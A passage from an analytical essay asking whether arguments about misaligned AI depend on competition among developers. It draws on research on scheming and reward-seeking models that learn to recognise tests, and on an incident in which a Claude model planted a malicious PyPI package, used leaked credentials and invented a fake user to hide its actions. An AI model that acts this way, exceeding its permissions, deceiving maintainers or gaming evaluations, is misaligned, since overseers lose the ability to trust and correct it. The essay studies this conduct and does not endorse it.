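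*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a 2026 follow-up, stresses that these differences can lead to radically different outcomes after training, even when behaviour in training is identical. A reward-seeker will probably keep doing whatever earns approval, which gives people some influence over it. A schemer has a long-term goal, so instrumental convergence fully applies to it.

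AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* describes a more direct route to power-seeking. Because knowledge, power and resources are useful in so many tasks, training could reward an AI for pursuing them until it did so even when they no longer raised its score. Such an AI would seek power without having to reason that it served some further end.

Developers test AIs before releasing them, which adds a second round of selection after training. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an "honest test", developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts and is caught. A schemer that wants to reach the outside world refuses, so the test may remove the more controllable kind of AI and keep the more dangerous one. A clumsy schemer could still mistake a test for a real opportunity, and methods that inspect an AI's internal workings might expose a skilful one. But if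 developers keep retraining a model until it passes, they may mainly teach it to recognise tests. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Learning to game the grader

Christiano helped invent the standard technique for training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and his recent warnings concern this general kind of training. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own would run things on Earth as humans do now, and an individual trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military.

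According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the reasoning behind the warning is that training gives AI an incentive to score well instead of teaching it to help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading as they become more complex. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) adds Christiano's remark that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants.

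All of this could happen with only one company. The warning is also consistent with Christiano's scepticism in the debate with Critch, because it concerns AI that does not serve its owners. In his argument, rivalry is a reason companies find it hard to stop.

### Whether training and rivalry select in the same way

Training and competition among firms are both forms of selection, but they act on different populations. Training would still reward whatever scored well even if a company had no rivals.

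Training and market competition can work against each other. For example, evaluators may reward flattery that customers come to dislike, and competition then gives companies a reason to fix their scoring. This works best for faults that hurt the buyer quickly and visibly. A customer is much less likely to notice that an AI behaves well only while somebody is watching.

Competition can also make the scoring worse. A company that has to release a new model every few months may leave faults in its tests that it would otherwise have repaired, or it may add customers' approval to the score, as in experiments where models compete for audiences. In the coding example, suppose a patient developer reduces the share of faulty tests from 2% to 0.1%. The motive to pass tests by any means would then need about 4,600 rounds to draw level instead of 227. Better tests slow the selection, but only a perfect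 set would remove it.

In this example, the wrong motive gains influence because the score is faulty, and competition affects how fast it does so. Competition has a larger role in Hendrycks's account of how selfish agents evolve, but that account is an addition to the usual agent-centred argument, which doesn't require competition.

### The case for a servile AI

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen also regards reinforcement learning as a form of selection, but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he argues that living things want to survive because they have to keep taking in food and energy, and natural selection eliminated those that made no effort to do so. A language model has no such history, and if its data centre lost power, it would stop and do nothing about it. It takes its goals from its users, so selection for usefulness should make it submissive.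 He expects harm to come instead from flattery, for example when a chatbot confirms a disturbed person's delusions.

He also thinks that instrumental convergence requires an impossible amount of planning. A chess player has about 30 possible moves in each of about 60 turns, which makes about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. An AI that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would face a far longer list, including termites, sunspots and nesting birds. Language models avoid this problem by choosing steps that seem plausible given human writing, which is full of human values. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would therefore never propose human flesh as a raw material.

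The calculation rules out an exhaustive search, but chess programs beat every human without one. An AI does not need to list every possible obstacle to deal with the one it faces. Carlsmith's version of the argument also deliberately avoids assuming an AI that maximises a single quantity, so an objection to such AIs does little to weaken it.

The inference from usefulness is more important. Developers cannot select for usefulness directly, because they can reward only what *looks* useful to whoever is judging. Field quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who hosted Christiano's lectures, making this point there by saying that producing answers humans like is different from pursuing the goals they intended. Heylighen describes the same problem in teachers, who teach to the test when they are judged by exam results, and in AI systems, which exploit loopholes in their scoring.

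He even imagines an AI that tries to save its user's job by digging up material to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can prevent this with guardrails. But this AI is acquiring power over a person who stands in the way of its task. It is doing so only to help its user, and instrumental convergence doesn't require any wish to dominate.

The gap between looking useful and being useful does not show that AI will seek power, either. That depends on which motives are likely to form, and Heylighen makes a good argument that a model trained on billions of human documents may well start with something close to ordinary decency. Mallen and Shlegeris agree that this early training still has a strong influence, but they expect that influence to decline as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

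### Reckless without a wish to survive

A case from 2026 tests both views. Anthropic's September assessment examines incidents in which four of its Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a secret piece of data on a target machine. It was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

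Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It decided to plant a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

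The model kept reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers tested this reasoning by replaying the episode from various points and changing the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes the fault as a combination of recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

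The incident counts against the idea that an AI without a survival instinct is safe. The researchers found no goal beyond the exercise, no cooperation with other AI systems and no attempt to escape oversight. The model still tried to get money, an identity and access to other people's computers, because each would help it finish the exercise. It met obstacles one at a time, as a person would, without first listing every conceivable one.

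It is much weaker evidence for a takeover. The model had no goals after the exercise ended, and it did not resist shutdown. Developers had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, and the task called for an attack. Two of the other models showed more restraint. One stopped after identifying its target as real, though it usually continued the attack in replays. The other became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

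Concealment did occur in separate tests of Mythos 5 by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers these tests, in which the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Christiano used this evaluation as an example in Toronto. According to Field, an agent posted malicious code on a public site, hid the evidence from the person who maintained the software, and invented a second user to vouch for it. The deception was again a means of completing the task.

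### What went wrong in training

If training had selected for this behaviour in a simple way, biased reasoning should have become more common as training went on. Anthropic looked for such a rise and found none. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and in 2.0% later. The company found no single root cause.

An experiment on another model makes the link to training more plausible. Researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged it to cheat for reward. In a simplified simulation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, it carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Rewarding cheating can therefore lead to more serious misbehaviour, although the experiment does not prove that this happened in Mythos 5.

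Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and its choice of which to release also mattered. The first version's training included some early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting defeat when a task was impossible, which staff suspected made it lazy. The second version's training left them out, and it also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the range the company had seen before, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

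This was selection among products, with staff in the role of customers. It resembles the process that structural accounts describe, in that a less safe system was chosen because people liked working with it. But Anthropic attributes the decision to usability and imperfect information, and a monopolist would also prefer a model that its users liked. Competition may have given usability more weight, but the assessment does not establish this.

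The same case gives a reason to value time. In a later experiment, researchers resumed training Mythos 5 from a midpoint, using a broader set of alignment exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher means more biased, fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The model that Anthropic had released scored 4.1. A developer with another year could have run this experiment before release.

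### Applying the test to the agent-centred account

The first question in the shared-premise test is whether the agent-centred account fails without competition. The best argument that it does is that a misaligned AI is much less dangerous if nobody releases it, and a developer with unlimited time could discard every suspicious model and keep looking for a better method. The newer exercises suggest that this search would make progress. Because the account predicts a catastrophe, it must explain why developers would stop searching too soon, and that explanation seems to require a developer who fears that a rival will get there first.

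The best reply is that a developer can stop searching because it believes it has succeeded. Anthropic says its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no legitimate solution. A patient developer would think of more such exercises, but not all of them, and a misaligned model that recognised tests could pass every one. The argument can then rely on the developer's ignorance instead of its fear of rivals.

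Whether the misaligned-agent argument needs competition depends mostly on whether dangerous misalignment can be detected before it is too late. If careful testing reveals it, a developer would release the system only under pressure or out of recklessness, and competition is the most likely source of both. If testing does not reveal it, even a developer with no competitors will eventually release a dangerous system. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the second case. Carlsmith's argument allows for either, since it requires only that unsafe systems look attractive enough for someone to deploy them. In both versions of the argument, competition belongs to the protective belt. It can make the predicted catastrophe earlier and far more probable, but a defender who had to give it up could explain the release by honest error instead.

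The two accounts also use "selection" in different senses. The agent-centred account would be hard to make without selection among behaviours during training. The structural account concerns selection among companies and states, which lose customers or territory if they keep people in charge. Someone who says that "selection favours what escapes control" could mean either, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

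If economists showed that companies which keep people in charge grow just as fast as those that do not, the structural account would lose its main mechanism. The agent-centred account would lose a reason to expect hasty releases, but its explanation of how an AI acquires the wrong goal would be unaffected. If researchers instead found a way of scoring behaviour that reliably produced the motives they intended, the agent-centred account would lose its central premise, even if companies competed as fiercely as before.

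A treaty could end the race by allowing only one laboratory, under international supervision, to build advanced AI. Anyone who thinks haste is the main problem would expect this to remove most of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect the laboratory's AI to kill everyone, unless the laboratory first found a fundamentally better method.

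## What the evidence shows about competition and safety

How much such a treaty would achieve depends on how competition affects safety in practice. The evidence comes from an experiment on language models, the history of aviation and nuclear power, and the conduct of AI developers, several of which held something back in 2026 while their rivals were close behind.

### Models that compete for an audience

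El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open language models, Qwen and Llama, to win customers, votes and readers, and checked whether the models became less honest as they became more persuasive. In the sales task, a model read a product description from Amazon and wrote two pitches. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played twenty customers with different biographies, who each chose one of the pitches. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The election task used biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and the social media task used news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

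They measured success by comparing each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. A model that had gained nothing from training would win 50% of the time. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows some results for training that included the customers' comments.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained version | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
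|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the election task also rose, from 27% to 30% of Qwen's messages and from 23% to 25% of Llama's. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media increased too, but stayed below 2%. One trained model described a watch case to customers as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from 78 to 80.

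El and Zou present their main results as percentage increases, which makes small numbers look dramatic. Their 189% rise in disinformation on social media is from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In sales, Llama went from about 23 misleading pitches to 27. Their abstract also combines results from different models, pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. Qwen's gain in votes was only 2.4 points in that version of the training.

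To show that competition favours dishonesty, a study must find both that dishonesty rises and that it helps a model win. The evidence that it helps is mixed. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but attracted almost no extra customers. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false. When Llama trained without the customers' comments, it won slightly more sales (56.3%), while its rate of misrepresentation rose only from 2.3% to 2.4%. Most of the gain in persuasiveness therefore probably came from something other than lying. Training another model on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change was due to the audience's preferences.

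The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, sex, education and income. Averaged over both models and both versions of the training, success rates rose more than in the original experiment in all three tasks, and populism and misrepresentation increased again. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

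In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which is very close to the simulated result. The test measured only persuasion, because participants did not buy anything and so could not discover that the case was not silicone and return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know more than simulated ones and may penalise invented claims.

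In this experiment, training selects among behaviours using an audience's approval as the score. The experiment supports the agent-centred premise that training on a flawed score can produce behaviour that goes against instructions, although exaggerating in an advertisement is very different from seeking power. No company in the experiment gains or loses customers, so it is relevant to the structural account only if sellers would use such models.

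Sellers would have good reason to copy the new style, which won 520 comparisons to 405, an advantage of 28%. Under the two-type rule, an advantage of that size would take a style from 1% of the market to half in about 18 rounds of copying. But the advantage belongs to the new style as a whole, so a seller who checked the pitches and threw out the misleading ones, fewer than 3% of the total, would keep most of it.

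It is less certain that sellers would bother to check, because the public bears most of the harm and sellers pay only if a court holds them liable. Some protection already exists. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

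### Why flying became safer

Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich use this example to argue that competition need not erode safety, and they attribute the improvement to better engineering, national and international regulation, and passengers who care about safety. Hendrycks accepts that competition does not always erode safety. In 1988 a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, which exposed serious failures in the airline's security. The legal settlements that followed contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy, so selection among companies worked against the one with weaker safeguards.

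Nuclear power is their other example. Its safety standards rose for decades, although early critics predicted that suppliers would compete to build reactors quickly and cheaply and that standards would fall. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents. Customers can hardly have done much to cause this, since few households can choose which reactor their electricity comes from, so regulation is a more likely explanation.

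Some analysts whom Boudry and Friederich cite think these regulations became excessive and held the industry back. If so, safety did put the industry at a competitive disadvantage. Strict rules protected careful reactor builders from careless ones, but not from competition with coal and gas. Similarly, a country's strict AI regulations might not protect its developers from competitors abroad.

The forces that made flying safer are weaker for AI. Airline passengers are on the plane if it crashes, so they share an interest in safety with everyone else on board. Someone who buys an AI system to write advertisements may never learn that it misled other people. Liability is also easier to establish for a plane crash, which leaves wreckage and has a known operator, than for a model that slightly misinformed thousands of voters.

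California and the European Union have begun to regulate AI, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices met the new requirements (OpenAI, 2026). These laws build partly on safety frameworks that AI companies wrote for themselves, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out. If competition weakens the frameworks, it may also weaken the standards that lawmakers take from them.

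Boudry and Friederich mention two further differences between nuclear power and AI. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant that leads to a meltdown. AI has so many uses that regulators would have to consider biological weapons, concentration of political power, systems that seize computing power, and dangers nobody has thought of yet. Engineers also understand how a reactor works much better than developers understand what happens inside an AI model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI likewise expects that it will be difficult to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity appears at each level of capability.

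Boudry and Friederich don't think either difference means that AI will become selfish. They argue that a widely used system will face many tests from many people, most of whom will reject selfish behaviour. But they accept that both differences could make AI harder to regulate. This weakens their comparison, because regulation was responsible for much of the outcome in both of their examples.

The examples are also about accidents rather than control. Flying became safer over the same decades that autopilots took over more of the work. On the structural account, people could lose control through systems that work well, and a good safety record would encourage companies to rely on them more. Aviation therefore gives a better reason to doubt that competing developers will release dangerous AI than to doubt that organisations will gradually stop needing people.

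### Promises that depend on rivals

The clearest evidence of competitive pressure on AI developers is in their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which determines the safeguards a dangerous model needs, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

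The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because a second model that helps anyone break into computers adds less danger if a rival's model already does so. Each careless release could therefore make the next one easier to justify, although the promise of more protective safeguards limits how far this can go. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and The Decoder noted that the clause came shortly after reports that OpenAI had made its safety reviews much shorter than for GPT-4. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

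Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI. In February 2026, the company announced a rewritten policy that no longer included this commitment (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that one executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

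Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

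It contains three commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them and delay if necessary. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

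None of these promises covers a close race against a careless rival, where Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. In the racing model, too, a leader takes the fewest precautions when its lead is small. The last promise, however, describes competition that improves safety, because developers would copy one another's safeguards if these were cheap.

Both policies are evidence of incentives. The companies expect competitive pressure and have planned for it, but no rival has replaced them. Anthropic also wrote in July that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. It would like outside bodies to judge the safety of all leading developers, and it would like countries to harmonise their rules. One would expect these preferences from a company that responds to competition reluctantly.

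### What it cost to slow down

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training. It could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, at which it requires safeguards during development as well as after release. SmarterX reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release and put the largest planned run for its most advanced model on hold. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which would use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

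OpenAI's rivals did not follow it at once. Axios reports that Anthropic had said four days earlier that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it kept to its safeguards. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies. The leading developers signed a joint letter about "pacing the frontier", but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped work altogether.

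In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by then. Later that month it paused training on its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's November report on managing frontier risk.

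On 28 September the company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The pauses did not make development slow by ordinary standards. Within six weeks of announcing the first, OpenAI had launched one model and was deciding whether to release the next.

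It is hard to tell how much ground OpenAI lost by pausing. On the day OpenAI announced its August pause, *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) described the company as already trailing Anthropic, so the pause cannot explain that gap. In September, OpenAI had too little computing power to meet demand and, as Siddiqui reports, stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that is turning customers away loses fewer sales by releasing its next model late.

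Pausing may even have helped OpenAI compete. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Companies compete for researchers as well as customers, and many researchers care about safety, so competing for them restrains developers. This restraint will weaken as AI does more of the research and developers need fewer human researchers.

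In an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was a lot in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's policy did not clearly require it to wait in such a close race.

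Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. If each model had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most 26 such steps a year.

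A single delay and a permanent change in staffing affect a company's competitive position differently. Suppose a company and its rivals all double in size every year. One six-week delay leaves the company about 8% smaller than it would have been, and the percentage gap does not widen. If it delays for six weeks every year, it will be a third smaller after five years. Monitoring costs and staff transfers resemble the repeated delays if they continue. The actual delay was still under way in early December, so nobody could yet measure whether a rival had gained from it.

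Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some capability instead of time. It removed material about cyberattacks from a model's training and accepted lower test scores. The lost skill matters mainly to customers who work on computer security, so Moonshot would probably lose few other customers to a rival because of it.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. This lost them some scientific credit, but probably few customers. Because both did this, neither could get ahead of the other by publishing first. Another developer could still find the same weaknesses and publish them, but it was too early to say whether anyone would.

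### Whether any of this is selection

The table shows which process was at work in each case and which account it bears on.

| Case | Process | Effect | Account it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models on an audience's approval | Selection among behaviours | More harmful content in most cases | Agent-centred, on how training goes wrong |
| Pan Am's bankruptcy | Selection among companies | Removed an airline with poor security | Structural |
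| Safer nuclear power | Mainly incentives created by regulation | Fewer accidents | Mainly agent-centred, on whether developers release dangerous systems |
| Clauses about competitors | Incentives | Weaker promises | Structural, and agent-centred on when developers release AI |
| OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay | Incentives | More time for safety work | Both |
| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | Selection among products by the developer | Kept back a model prone to unauthorised behaviour | Agent-centred |
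| Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material | A developer's choice of training data | Less skill at hacking | Agent-centred, on how much harm a misaligned system could do |
| Withheld cryptographic methods | Incentives | Less risk of misuse | Neither directly |

The only company in the table that went out of business was an airline with poor security. None of the AI cases shows a careless developer displacing a careful one, which selection among developers would eventually cause. But a few months is too short a time to expect that, and the disadvantages of restraint were mostly small or temporary.

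The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of what Boudry and Friederich call domestication, because the developer noticed an unwanted trait and held back the model that had it. Anthropic, by contrast, released the more usable but slightly less aligned version of Mythos 5. These two decisions show that developers sometimes select for control and sometimes against it, but two cases cannot establish which is more common. They also provide no evidence about faults that no test detected.

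The pauses are evidence against the strong claim that no company can slow down alone, but weaker evidence against the claim that no company can stay slow. Freedman told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. The structural account emphasises market pressure, while the agent-centred account emphasises the difficulty of verification.

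### What would count against the claim

The claim that competition favours escape from human control is hard to disprove, because its defenders can call every pause temporary and say that selection has not had enough time. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance how large an advantage they expect and how soon it should appear.

Leading AI developers are poorly suited to such a test because there are few of them and they differ in size, talent and access to chips. Banks, insurers and other companies that use AI are more suitable. Researchers could find thousands of similar companies, record which ones require a person to approve important decisions, and follow their market shares. A new law that required human approval in one region but not in its neighbour would make the comparison fairer, because the companies would not have chosen whether to require it.

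Suppose companies with human approval start with half the market and companies without it start with the other half. If those without it have a 10% yearly advantage, the two-type rule gives them 72% after ten years. If the shares hardly move in that time, an advantage that large is very unlikely. A 1% advantage would give them only 52%, a change researchers could easily miss. But with a 1% advantage they would need more than four centuries to reach 99% of the market, so an advantage of that size would not support a prediction that humans will soon lose control.

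That result would count against selection among companies, but incentives could still matter, since all the companies might drop human approval together without changing their market shares. To test for incentives, researchers could compare companies in crowded markets with companies that have few rivals. If both handed over decisions at the same rate, competition could not be the main reason. Among AI developers, the corresponding evidence would be a company taking as much care in a close race as with a comfortable lead. Anthropic's delay is one observation of this kind, and it would be stronger evidence if the company repeated it after losing ground.

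A small change to El and Zou's experiment could test whether rivalry in training contributes to misleading pitches. Each simulated customer would see one pitch and decide whether to buy, instead of choosing between two, so the model would have no rival. If it became just as misleading as in the original experiment, the cause would be the reward for persuasion, and competition between sellers would have added nothing. Letting customers check the facts would show whether the problem disappears when buyers are better informed.

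These tests should all focus on work that AI already does about as well as people, because a company that still needs human judgement has a separate reason to keep it. The claim should be easiest to confirm where human approval takes time and adds nothing that customers pay for. If companies that still required approval there kept their market share for a decade without legal protection, the claim would fail even where it is most likely to hold.
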